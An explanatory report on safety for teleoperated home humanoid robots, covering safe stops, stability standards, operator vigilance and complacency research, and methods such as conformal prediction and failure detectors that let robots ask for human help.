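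Tau is interested in cooking, although a hot stove would be an obvious thing to forbid. According to *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026), the company's founder shared a video in December 2026 of a robot making him a burger in one continuous take. If customers come to expect robots that cook, the robot will need a safe way to stop while holding a hot pan.

### When the operator disappears

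A connection timeout makes the robot begin a safe stop if it receives no signal from the operator's station for a set time. If the station sends a signal ten times a second and the timeout is 300 ms, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 15 cm before the robot reacts. On the connection described earlier, with its brief spikes to 500 ms, this timeout would stop the robot three or four times an hour. A timeout of 600 ms would avoid those interruptions but let the arm travel 30 cm. A better design slows the arm after the first few missing signals and stops it if no more arrive.

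The robot should also check when the station sent each signal. Signals that arrive regularly but two seconds late leave no gap for a simple timeout to detect. (An attacker who forges signals is a separate problem.)

The remote operator's equipment can fail, as can the network. According to Newsroom America's summary of *I watched a humanoid robot clean my apartment*, the MIT Technology Review article about Tau, the robot struggled on the building's front stairs and kept stalling during the first visit. Weinzierl, Tau's co-founder, attributed the stalls to heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. Tau did not charge for the visit and offered another.

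A timeout that checks only the network could miss a failure like this one, because the operator's computer might keep sending signals after the hand controllers had stopped working. The robot would then treat the last hand position as a current command. Some industrial robots have a control that moves the machine only while a person holds a switch. A home robot that needed a signal from such a switch to keep moving would stop if the controller overheated or the operator fainted.

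A technician whose equipment has shut down can't tell Tau's robot to lie down, so the robot must be able to start a safe stop without that command.

*Invasion of the Home Humanoid Robots* (2025) describes a milder failure during a reporter's visit to the home of 1X's chief executive. NEO struggled with a refrigerator door because its Wi-Fi connection had dropped. A technician, hidden from view, restarted the Wi-Fi and then guided the robot through the task. An operator in another city usually couldn't restart a customer's router, so a robot in a customer's home may have to wait much longer for help.

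### A stop control for the household

People in the home need their own way to stop the robot, since they may see a danger that its cameras miss. The usual solution is a large button on the robot, but pressing it means coming close to a malfunctioning machine. An emergency stop can also make a legged robot less stable. On a four-legged robot from Rainbow Robotics, the emergency button on the rear puts every joint into a heavily damped state, in which the robot resists being pushed but accepts no commands and may sink to the floor. The manual reserves the button for real emergencies because the robot loses controlled stability, so repeated use can add risk.

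A home robot needs both an emergency stop and a pause control that keeps it balanced, so that a resident can make it wait for a dog to pass without making it collapse. At least one of these controls should be a portable button that communicates directly with the robot, so that it works without the internet. A spoken "stop" would help someone whose hands are full, though Tau would first have to turn the microphones back on. The robot could recognize the word without sending any sound to the company.

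Restarting a robot needs more care than stopping it. A safety framework for humanoids from Scianca (2021) distinguishes temporary overrides, which last only as long as the safety problem, from overrides that end the task until a person intervenes. A temporary override is suitable when a dog is in the hallway. After a collision or an emergency stop, a person should check the room before the robot restarts. Ken Goldberg warns that a fallen robot may thrash as it gets up, which is a good reason not to let it get up unsupervised.

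### Why a legged robot is hard to stop

A wheeled robot with a wide, heavy base can cut power to its motors, apply its brakes and stay where it is, but a humanoid falls when it loses power. Locking its joints does not reliably prevent a fall, and Prather and Keller advise engineers to assume that a locked pose is unstable.

A motionless robot stays up only if its centre of mass is above the area enclosed by its feet. A walking robot moves its centre of mass beyond that area and then catches itself with the next step. A simplified model of walking gives the distance ahead of the centre of mass at which the robot must place its foot to come to rest:

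d = v × √(h/g)

Here v is the walking speed and h is the height of the centre of mass. At 0.5 m/s, with a centre of mass 0.8 m high, d is about 14 cm. If the supporting foot doesn't already reach that point, the robot must take another step before it can stop, and a toy or a small child may be in the way. Rainbow Robotics tells users of its four-legged robot to allow up to about a metre for a safety stop on flat ground.

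Prather and Keller's report suggests a scale for how robots respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power. The scale is a non-binding example for future standards.

| Level | The robot's response | Problem for a humanoid at home |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts all power at once | It falls |
| 1 | Applies brakes | It may topple in a rigid pose |
| 2 | Curls up, whatever is around it | It may come down on a person or pet |
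| 3 | Senses its surroundings and moves to a safe state | The sensors or the plan may be wrong |
| 4 | Always works in a way that makes a sudden failure harmless | It may have to refuse many chores |

Tau's lying-down routine resembles level 2. A technician who checks the floor through the cameras before starting the routine adds some of the judgement of level 3, but that judgement is missing when the operator is cut off.

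Researchers are trying to predict whether a stop will succeed. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes a neural network that estimates whether a humanoid could stop safely from its current state. The network can trigger the stop while a safe stop is still possible. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) combines a learned stopping routine with two estimates of its chance of success. If either estimate is unfavourable, the robot switches to a damped fall. In a home, a damped fall is better than an uncontrolled one, but the robot should also account for anyone standing next to it.

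### Choosing a safe stop

The easiest case is a robot that is standing empty-handed when it loses its operator. It should stop its arms and keep its balance controller running so that it stays upright. At Tau, onboard software assists with balance while the operator steers, according to Mugglehead's *Remote-controlled humanoid robots start cleaning homes in San Francisco*, so a robot that loses its operator won't necessarily fall. It can stand only until its battery runs out, though, and Fortune puts NEO's battery life at four hours.

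If no operator returns, the robot should lower itself while it still has enough power to do so slowly. Tau's robot needs nearly 1.4 metres of clear floor to lie down. Lying in a narrow hallway, it would be a trip hazard, and lying across a doorway, it could trap someone in a room. A robot that has stopped in a doorway should step out of it before lying down, if it can do so without approaching anyone.

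A robot carrying a full glass of water should stop walking, hold the glass level and put it down on a clear surface within reach. Lying down would spill the water and probably break the glass. If there is no clear surface within reach, the robot should keep holding the glass and call for help. It may not always succeed, since NEO might drop a cup even when a technician is controlling it, according to Scholastic.

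Stopping hard can also cause a spill. When the glass decelerates at a rate a, the surface of the water tilts by an angle whose tangent is a/g. At 2.5 m/s², the water in a glass 7 cm wide rises about 9 mm at the front edge before it starts to slosh. Braking at 1 m/s² reduces the rise to less than 4 mm, but a robot moving at 0.5 m/s then needs 12.5 cm to stop instead of 5 cm. If a child is in the way, the robot should brake hard even if the water spills.

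When a robot is carrying a pan of hot oil near a child, a spill may injure the child more than a slow bump would. Freezing is also a poor option, because the robot would be left holding the pan where someone could walk into it. The best protection is to keep people out of the kitchen from the start and to move the pan only when there is a clear place to put it down.

On a staircase, lying down could send the robot sliding to the bottom, and freezing in the middle of a step could make it topple. An average humanoid that tumbled down a flight 2.5 metres high would release about 1,600 joules, three times as much as in a fall on level ground. The robot should finish the step, put both feet on the same tread and hold the handrail if it has a free hand, then continue to the nearest landing.

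Tau's robot may not be able to do the last part. Koch told CBS News that it doesn't know how to walk upstairs. If the operator's equipment had overheated while the robot was halfway up a flight, the robot would have had no safe stop within reach and could at best have stood there until someone came. Tau's staff already bring the robot to the home, so they could carry it up the stairs. A robot kept in its owner's home should stay on one floor until it can reach a landing without an operator.

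### What the safety standards require

The main standard for home robots is ISO 13482, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots*. The edition in force in mid-2026 was published in 2014, and ISO, the international standards body, last confirmed it in 2020. The standard covers "mobile servant robots". Under it, makers should design hazards out where possible, add protective measures and tell users about the remaining risks. Its subjects include speed and force limits, emergency stops and unintended contact.

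The 2014 edition is much less helpful about balance. It requires makers to minimize the risk that a robot will overturn or fall because of a failure or foreseeable misuse, and refers them to stability tests for wheelchairs. As Prather and Keller point out, it doesn't address robots that balance themselves or change their base of support by taking steps.

The replacement standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026. Its 2024 draft has separate clauses on power failure, instability while carrying loads, stability control and wireless command devices, all of which matter for a humanoid at home. The 2024 draft excludes cleaning robots that certain other standards cover, but it includes robots with several uses if any of those uses falls within its scope, so it would probably cover a humanoid that both cleans and fetches things.

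The standard that deals most directly with balance, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft under consultation in mid-2026. It covers robots that need active control to stay upright and could become unstable without power, which describes Tau's robot and NEO well. But it applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and it refers readers to ISO 13482 for robots elsewhere. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are solely under an operator's control, so even in a factory it would not cover a humanoid while a person was steering every movement.

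Once ISO finishes the industrial standard, a maker of home humanoids could borrow its balance requirements, but would still have to show that they work in a home. Prather and Keller found no standard test for whether a robot's balance protections work. They argue that the usual measure, dangerous failures per hour, suits components better than behaviour, because a robot can fall on a loose rug even when every part works properly. A more useful figure for a home robot would be how often it stops safely in each situation it is likely to meet, including while carrying a full glass.

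## Keeping the operator attentive and ready to take over

Onboard protections cover hazards that develop in about a second, but the operator still has to catch slower ones, such as a child wandering towards the arm or a medicine box with the wrong label. The response times calculated earlier apply to an alert operator, which is a reasonable assumption at the start of a visit. After forty minutes of watching a robot fold towels correctly, the same operator may respond more slowly or miss the danger altogether.

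### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automation can make an operator's job harder, mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator an arbitrary collection of difficult cases. Automation also removes the routine work that would have taught the operator to handle them. In a home, an operator who folds twenty shirts a day through a robot gets good at it, but once the robot's policy can fold shirts, the operator handles only the failures, such as a shirt snagged on a chair, and gets little practice.

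Operators lose their control skills when they don't use them. An experienced plant operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it swing around the target. After a long period of only watching, the expert may perform like the novice and be unable to tell whether a fault or their own clumsy control is causing the swinging. Bainbridge argued that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, because something has probably already gone wrong.

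Remote operators also need to know what has been happening. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a remote operator who answers a robot's call has a few seconds to do this.

Automation can also hide a developing failure by compensating for it until it no longer can. According to Scholastic, NEO can stay on its feet if someone bumps it. If a toddler pulled on the robot's leg, an operator looking through the head camera might see only a slight sway and never learn the cause. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. For a humanoid, that could mean warning the operator whenever the balance controller is correcting more than usual.

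Home robots still fail often, so the argument applies more to the reliable robots that companies hope to have in a few years. Bainbridge's last irony was that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. By this reasoning, a company that cuts training as its robots improve would be making a mistake. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited her argument three decades later and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained.

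### How long people can keep watching

During the Second World War, British radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, looking for the blips that marked German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. In his Clock Test, a pointer moved around a blank dial one step a second, and people had to report its rare jumps of two steps.

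*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review chapter concerned with tank crews, reports that observers' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour session and then more slowly. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15. Bainbridge concluded that people cannot do the basic monitoring for unlikely faults, and that an automatic alarm has to do it.

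Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* reports that robots are typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, so an operator could have to watch for 15 to 50 minutes while a robot does a job that takes a person five.

Operators may miss more dangers over time because they become worse at telling a dangerous moment from a harmless one, because they become more reluctant to raise an alarm, or because they stop looking. Signal detection theory offers a way to separate the loss of discrimination from the reluctance. It measures sensitivity as

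d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real dangers that the operator reports, F is the share of harmless events that the operator wrongly reports, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an operator starts a shift by stopping the robot in 85% of dangerous moments and 10% of harmless ones. An hour later, the figures are 75% and 5%. Sensitivity is about 2.3 both times. The operator can still tell the difference equally well but now wants more evidence before pressing the button.

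Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether falling sensitivity or growing caution matters more. That year, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell, while Broadbent and Gregory found that caution grew. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, notes recent challenges to the idea that sensitivity declines. One reason is that a person who looks away or daydreams reports nothing, which can resemble a mixture of lower sensitivity and greater caution.

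When operators fail to stop the robot in time, the company should find out why, because the remedies differ. If operators are too reluctant to stop the robot, managers can stop counting unnecessary stops against them. If operators are looking away, they need a break. Sharper video would not fix either problem.

The clock results may not carry over directly to homes. A double step is faint and brief, whereas a child coming through a door is large and stays in view, and people detect signals better the longer they last, up to about four seconds. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes contradictory results from more complicated displays. Jerison's observers watched three displays at once, and their performance began to decline from the first signal. Adams and his colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although their observers missed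 signals throughout. Supervising a partly automated car is closer to supervising a robot, and drivers who did this in a simulator got worse at detecting hazards over a 40-minute drive.

### Complacency

How closely operators watch a machine also depends on what they expect of it. Researchers use the term complacency for checking automation too little because one assumes it is working. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) tested this with 24 adults on a simple flight simulation. Participants steered a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, and participants had ten seconds to correct any that the software missed.

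For half the participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes. The people with changing reliability were soon catching more than 80% of the faults the software missed, while those with constant reliability stayed well below that. When the researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up. Surprisingly, people stopped checking the constant software about as readily when it missed seven faults per block as when it missed two, and their detection rates did not differ significantly.

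Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 participants. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes. But when participants only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied.

That exception is encouraging for a company that gives each operator one robot and nothing else to do. It doesn't cover an operator who also writes notes, talks to the resident or helps with another robot. The experiments also had at least two software failures every ten minutes, far more than a good home robot should produce, so they can't show how closely people would watch a robot that fails once a month. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of such research, found complacency in experts as well as beginners and concluded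 that simple practice does not overcome it.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

Even an operator who notices a failure at once may deal with it badly. People respond more slowly and less well when they take over from automation they have been watching than when they have been doing the task themselves. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Much of it comes from a loss of situation awareness, which is the operator's understanding of what is happening around the robot, what it means and what is likely to happen next.

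Endsley and Kiris gave people an expert system, a program that makes recommendations or decisions, for a navigation task. After the program failed, people who had depended on it took longer to decide what to do, and slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness. These effects depended heavily on how much control people had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from actively working out the route to passively receiving it.

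Endsley and Kaber then asked which parts of a job a machine can take over without this problem. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), 30 people did a simulated control task while different combinations of person and computer monitored the displays, generated options, chose one and carried it out. Automating the last step helped most under normal conditions but harmed recovery when the automation failed. Letting the computer choose reduced workload and improved situation awareness, but performance rose only slightly. When person and computer generated options jointly, they did significantly worse than either did alone.

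For a home robot, carrying out a chosen action means moving the arms, which is what the robot's control policy is for. Supervisory control therefore gives the best routine performance but poor recovery from failures.

Onnasch and colleagues found the same trade-off in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. More automation improved routine performance but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. This seems to conflict with Endsley and Kaber's finding that automated choices improved awareness, but the pooled result from 18 experiments deserves more weight than one from 30 people. Robot makers can't do much about the harm, though, because a robot has to do more than analyse information to complete chores such as folding laundry.

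### What a remote operator cannot sense

Participants in these experiments had everything they needed on a screen, but a remote operator has to understand a real room without the use of several senses.

Touch is the most obvious sense that a remote operator loses. A person who picks up a kettle can tell from its weight whether it is full and from its handle whether it is hot. Without force feedback, the operator has to infer both from the video.

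People can see about 200 degrees from side to side, so they notice a dog coming up beside them. If a robot's head camera covers 90 degrees, three-quarters of the floor around the robot is out of view. Wrist cameras help with objects near the gripper but show little of the room. The operator can see more by turning the robot's head, but will only do so if there is a reason to.

Sounds such as running footsteps, breaking glass or a shout of "careful!" can alert an operator to something behind the robot. Tau's operators hear none of this because the microphones are off. This gives households more privacy, but the operator has to spot every hazard by eye.

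An operator who joins after a call also doesn't know what happened beforehand. A live picture doesn't show that the resident put a hot pan down two minutes ago or that a child has just gone behind the sofa.

### A takeover, step by step

Suppose a robot carrying a mug of hot tea stops halfway across a living room and calls an operator. The operator has to do the following before the tea is safe.

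| Step | What the operator must do | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Notice the call and open the right robot's video | Drowsiness or another task |
| Look | Find the arms, the mug and anyone nearby | Narrow view and no sound |
| Understand | Work out why the robot stopped | No knowledge of the last minute |
| Predict | Judge what the people, the robot and the tea will do next | No feel for how full the mug is |
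| Decide | Choose whether to wait, instruct, steer or stop the robot | Little practice with rare cases |
| Command | Move the arm | Rusty hand control and no force feedback |
| Check | See whether the command worked | Network delay |

Slides by the company SA Technologies divide the out-of-the-loop problem into detecting that a system has failed and understanding its state. A loud alert helps only with detection. For example, a robot carrying tea may have stopped because a child ran past, because its foot is on a toy, or because its control policy doesn't recognize a new rug. The operator sees a motionless living room in all three cases, but the robot can safely walk on only in the third. An operator who had been watching might have seen the child and understood why the robot stopped.

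The operator must also know which control mode the robot is in. In 1992, an Airbus A320 crashed on its approach to Strasbourg. The slides list a mode error as a possible cause, in which the crew may have set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute instead of a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. A home operator could similarly think the robot is waiting for instructions when it is already copying their hands. If they then reached for their own coffee, the robot would copy the movement and spill any tea it was holding.

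The operator's hands may also be in a different position from the robot's at takeover. If the robot's hand is at chest height and the operator's hands are in their lap, a robot that immediately copied their position would drop its arm and spill the tea. The software can avoid this by copying only movements made after the takeover, or by asking the operator to line up their hands with an outline of the robot's. Operators also need a moment to shift mentally from monitoring to controlling. Bainbridge cites work by Ephrath and Young on the time this takes, even for people who choose when to switch.

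### Experience and attention among robot operators

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined how experience affects the decision to step in. They asked 27 people to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels, each with a place where the robot would get stuck or take a poor route. Participants could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much of the tunnel the robot covered.

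The 11 novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stalled or came near a wall. The 11 intermediate and 5 experienced participants gave it more time to recover by itself. Robots covered more ground after help from either of these groups than from novices, whose interventions were not significantly better than leaving the robot alone. In one tunnel, the robot did better without human help. Confidence is evidently a poor way to choose operators. Among the 19 people who rated theirs, novices averaged 7.0 out of 10, experienced participants 6.8, and intermediate participants only 4.2.

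These differences are less certain than the reported significance levels suggest. The analysis appears to treat all 108 interventions as independent, although each person made four of them, and there were only five experienced participants. Whether operators should wait also depends on what could go wrong. Waiting is sensible when the worst outcome is an unexplored tunnel. If the robot is holding a knife near someone, the novices' habit of intervening early is better, because an unnecessary stop wastes only a few seconds. A company should therefore teach operators to wait when a chore stalls but intervene quickly when someone could be hurt.

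Where operators look may matter as much as when they act. *Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) tracked the eyes of 12 people as they watched eight minutes of recorded video. The video showed two wheeled robots with arms, each shown by three cameras, working in a kitchen or living room or searching a hallway for a missing person. The study compared how often people switched their gaze to a robot during an activity with the share of time that activity took up.

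Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions attracted more looks than their duration would predict, while driving and idling attracted fewer. This is a reasonable way to follow a chore, but the operator could fail to watch the robot's base as the robot backs towards a crawling baby. People who watched the same kind of scene agreed fairly well about which actions deserved attention, but varied more in how they responded to particular motions.

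In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the participants had no experience with the system, there were no accidents to catch, and nobody took control. Participants were asked to talk aloud to the robots to stay engaged, which may have changed where they looked. The study is useful for deciding what to measure in working operators, but it doesn't estimate how many hazards they would miss.

### Operators' working conditions

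Most of the jobs journalists have described involve collecting training data, with no resident nearby. Fernando Flores, a senior robotic pilot at the San Francisco start-up Encord, can spend eight hours a day making robot arms pour a cup of coffee, according to Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026). He repeats the action hundreds of times, which he says can cause some discomfort. OODA Loop's *The Robot in Your Kitchen* describes about a dozen young people in headsets shuffling around a mock kitchen with bent elbows. One bends at the waist to pick up a bottle while keeping her hands in view of the headset's camera.

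These workers are active throughout, so physical strain and repetition are more likely to be problems than the decline in attention that Mackworth measured during passive watching. Someone who supervises a home robot after hours of this work could suffer from both kinds of problem. The work also only partly prepares them for emergencies. Flores deletes attempts in which he spills the coffee because Encord's clients want clean examples, but an operator in a home has to deal with the spill.

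Companies have begun employing operators abroad. The Miami Herald reports that Gatsby has used a teleoperator in Mexico to clean an American home, and that Tutor Intelligence, which trains factory robots, has remote staff in Mexico and the Philippines as well as Boston. Encord plans to start a teleoperation centre in California and could later move the work somewhere cheaper. Distance adds to network delay, and time zones can add to fatigue. An operator in Manila supervising a 2 p.m. visit in San Francisco would be working at five or six in the morning, and losing sleep makes it even harder to watch for rare events.

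### Breaks, practice and other remedies

Telling operators to concentrate is the easiest remedy and has the least evidence behind it. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive made no difference. Arizona prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but fear of prosecution is unlikely to keep operators alert for hours, since even operators hunting submarines could not stay alert that long. Other remedies can fail in less obvious ways. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea that a solution can make the problem worse from automation to training, procedures and design.

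Breaks are the best-supported way to keep operators attentive. In Mackworth's experiments, a half-hour rest or even a telephone call could reduce or eliminate the decline in attention over time. Jenkins found in 1958 that 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced it. A company could build in similar breaks by having the robot pause at the end of each small task. It could also rotate operators every half hour, but each replacement would arrive without knowing what had happened in the home. The outgoing operator should therefore stay for a few minutes to explain where the people, pets and hot objects are, preferably while the robot is standing still.

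Giving operators something to do between interventions works only if it makes them think about the robot. Plant managers used to require regular log entries, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Talking aloud is more promising. All 12 people in the *Attune* study did it, but the study had no silent group for comparison, and one participant said that speaking made it harder to remember why they had looked somewhere. Decisions that the job already requires, such as choosing the next room or approving where the robot will put a glass, are probably better than invented tasks because they keep the operator active in the way that Endsley and Kiris thought mattered.

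To preserve operators' skill, Bainbridge proposed a short period of manual control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. In another experiment in their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had 24 young adults alternate between ten-minute periods of manual and automated work. Their performance did not drop significantly when they resumed manual control. However, only six people tried each kind of automation, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest decline, and ten minutes is too short for skills to fade. Participants noticed no more than half of the small deviations in the automated task, which suggests that practice preserves the ability to take over better than it preserves attention.

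Manual practice is unusually easy to justify with a home robot, because an operator can fold every tenth shirt by controlling the robot manually, and the company gets another demonstration for its training data. Operators still need a simulator to practice for rare emergencies. A crude one can teach how the robot generally behaves, but training quick reactions requires a realistic one with the right delay and arm movements. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies because unforeseen faults can't be simulated. For the operator of a home robot, a good strategy would be to make people safe first, then put down anything hot or sharp, and only then find out what went wrong.

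Planted test events make a rare signal more common, and people detect more signals when signals are frequent. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals continued to do better after the signals became rare. Tests also let a company give operators feedback on their performance, which reduced the decline in Mackworth's experiments. An operator who works 30 hours a week and is tested every half hour would have 60 results a week. If the operator catches 90% of the test events, the margin of error on that rate is about eight percentage points.

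Bainbridge warned against deliberately making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it. A company can avoid this loss of trust by adding a simulated hazard to the video instead of making the robot misbehave, much as airports insert images of weapons into baggage scans. The display should reveal the test as soon as the operator responds, and the company should run it only when a sudden stop would be harmless. The simulated hazard must never cover part of the live picture where a real child might appear.

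Replaying the last few seconds before a call could show the operator some of what they missed. *Attune* replays video from five seconds before a change of gaze to help people explain why they looked away. Some participants found that this brought back the context, but one could not tell whether it had helped them remember or made them "fake remember." Replay may be more useful to a person taking over a robot, who needs facts about the room more than memories of their own thoughts, but the study did not test takeovers. Five seconds of video takes 2.5 seconds to watch at double speed, which is too long if the arm is still moving. The robot should stop first and show the live picture beside the replay.

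Displays of the robot's intention are meant to prevent surprises. The software could draw the path the arm is about to take or highlight the object it plans to grasp. In the *Attune* study, half of the participants ranked the robot's behaviour as the main reason for shifting their gaze, and people tended to look where they thought the robot's intentions made looking worthwhile. This is a good reason to test intention displays, but it doesn't show that they improve takeovers. If a display shows a movement one second before it happens, the operator gains up to a second to stop it. But the display depends on the same policy that controls the arm. If the policy mistakes a child's sleeve for a towel, the display will label the sleeve "towel", and the operator may believe it.

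## Making the robot ask for help at the right moment

People are poor at watching a mostly reliable robot for long, so a company may prefer remote assistance, in which software, rather than a person, detects problems and requests help. If the software fails to detect a mug slipping out of the gripper, it sends no request, and even an excellent operator can't help. But if it sends a request about every mug, the operator must again watch all day, or starts approving requests without looking.

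### Four reasons to call an operator

A robot may be unsure what someone wants. "Put the bowl in the microwave" is ambiguous if there are two bowls on the counter, and dangerous if one of them is metal. The robot can detect this uncertainty before it moves, when waiting for an answer does little harm.

The robot may also see something unlike its training images, such as a kitchen set up for a birthday party. Software can measure how unusual the camera images are and call an operator when the measurement passes some limit, but every home is unusual. *SAFE* (2025), which describes a failure detector for robot policies, argues that treating anything new as a failure is too restrictive for general-purpose policies, because they often meet new tasks and sometimes succeed at them.

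Other software predicts failure by estimating whether the robot's current attempt is going wrong. This can catch a slipping mug even in a familiar kitchen, but often only after the mug has started to slip.

Finally, a company can require approval for certain actions no matter how confident the robot is. Good candidates are handing over medicine, lighting the stove, opening the front door and throwing away papers. An approval rule is the best protection against a robot that is confidently wrong, and the company can predict how many calls the rule will cause. But the robot still has to recognize the action. If it mistakes a pill organizer for a box of beads, it will tidy the pills away without asking.

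### Asking about an unclear instruction

A language model can assign a probability to each possible meaning of an instruction, but those probabilities are often too high or too low. A robot that acts whenever the top option reaches 80% may therefore be wrong much more than 20% of the time. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to turn unreliable scores into a set of answers with a known error rate.

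For each instruction, KnowNo's language model proposes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. To calibrate the system, people go through N past cases and mark the correct option in each. The software gives every case a score,

score = 1 − probability the model gave to the correct option

so a high score means that the model put little weight on the right answer. The company chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. The software sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as its threshold q. In a new case, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts on it. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

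With 400 past cases and an acceptable error rate of 15%, q is the 341st lowest score. Suppose that score is 0.7, so the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, the robot keeps both and asks for help. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.85, only that option remains and the robot goes ahead without asking.

The options the robot keeps will include the correct one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new case comes from the same mix as the 400 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it has a 341 in 401 chance, or just over 85%, of falling at or below the threshold. An unlucky batch of past cases could still make the threshold too low, so Ren and colleagues calibrated for a higher probability than the one they wanted to guarantee. To be 99% sure of reaching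 85% with 400 cases, the company has to calibrate for about 89%.

This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate. With another model, which favoured options D and E over A and B, KnowNo still reached its target but asked for help in 86% of cases. A worse model takes up more of the operator's time instead of causing more mistakes.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the old ones, and four hundred cases from San Francisco flats are a poor guide to a farmhouse with a wood stove. The guarantee is also an average over all cases, so a robot could meet an 85% target while being right about every sock and wrong about most metal bowls.

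Ren and colleagues suggest that a home robot could collect its calibration cases from the people it lives with. That would fix the mismatch, but at ten questions a day a household would need 40 days to supply 400 answers. The resident is often the right person to ask anyway, since a remote operator cannot know which bowl the resident meant.

The team tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, using deliberately ambiguous requests. In one type of request, an apple and a bottle of water stood on the counter and the person asked the robot to throw "it" away because it was rotten. With a target success rate of 85%, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. A simpler method, which added up the uncalibrated probabilities, needed help in 81% of trials to match that success rate. Without help, the robot chose an acceptable plan in 62% of trials.

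However, the robot completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee covers which step the robot chooses, not how well it carries that step out. For example, a robot can correctly decide to put the apple in the bin and then drop it on the floor.

Chores with several steps need a further change because each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not independent. KnowNo handles this by calibrating on whole sequences and scoring each one by its least certain step. When a robot arm sorted three toy foods according to a person's partly hidden preferences, it asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. An operator called that often could do little else. These tests were meant to be confusing, though, so an ordinary request to vacuum the hall should cause fewer questions.

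### Detecting a movement that is going wrong

The failure detector in *SAFE* uses the policy's internal representation of the situation, a long list of numbers computed just before the policy produces a movement. These numbers tend to differ between attempts that are succeeding and attempts that are failing, and a small neural network turns them into a failure score. The network learns from recordings of successful and failed attempts. People have to label whether each attempt succeeded, but not when it went wrong. Running the network adds less than a millisecond.

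Because normal scores change over the course of a task, the alarm threshold changes too:

threshold at time t = average score of successful runs at time t + margin at time t

Conformal prediction sets the margin so that a new successful run has a probability of at least 1 − α of staying below the threshold throughout. If a company sets α to 0.05, at most about 5% of successful runs should cause a false alarm. The method doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any minimum share of failures, which matters more to someone standing next to the robot than the false alarm rate.

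On simulated tasks the detector had not been trained on, its best version gave a failed attempt a higher failure score than a successful one about 78% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the best alternative reached about 74%.

Home conditions are likely to be harder. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of detector on a real robot arm after changing the clutter, lighting, objects and wording of the instructions. They scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For a robot running the policy π0, the detector scored 0.41. Adding altered scenes and reworded instructions to its training and calibration raised this to 0.54. But an alarm that went off on every attempt would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed. With another policy, the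 improved detector beat the constant alarm, 0.81 to 0.77.

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) tried to make the alarm more informative. Their method, MIND, splits the policy's internal numbers into features with names such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". If the closing feature is active but the nearness feature is not, MIND reports that the policy is closing the gripper too early. Such an explanation could spare an operator some of the work of finding out why a robot has stopped.

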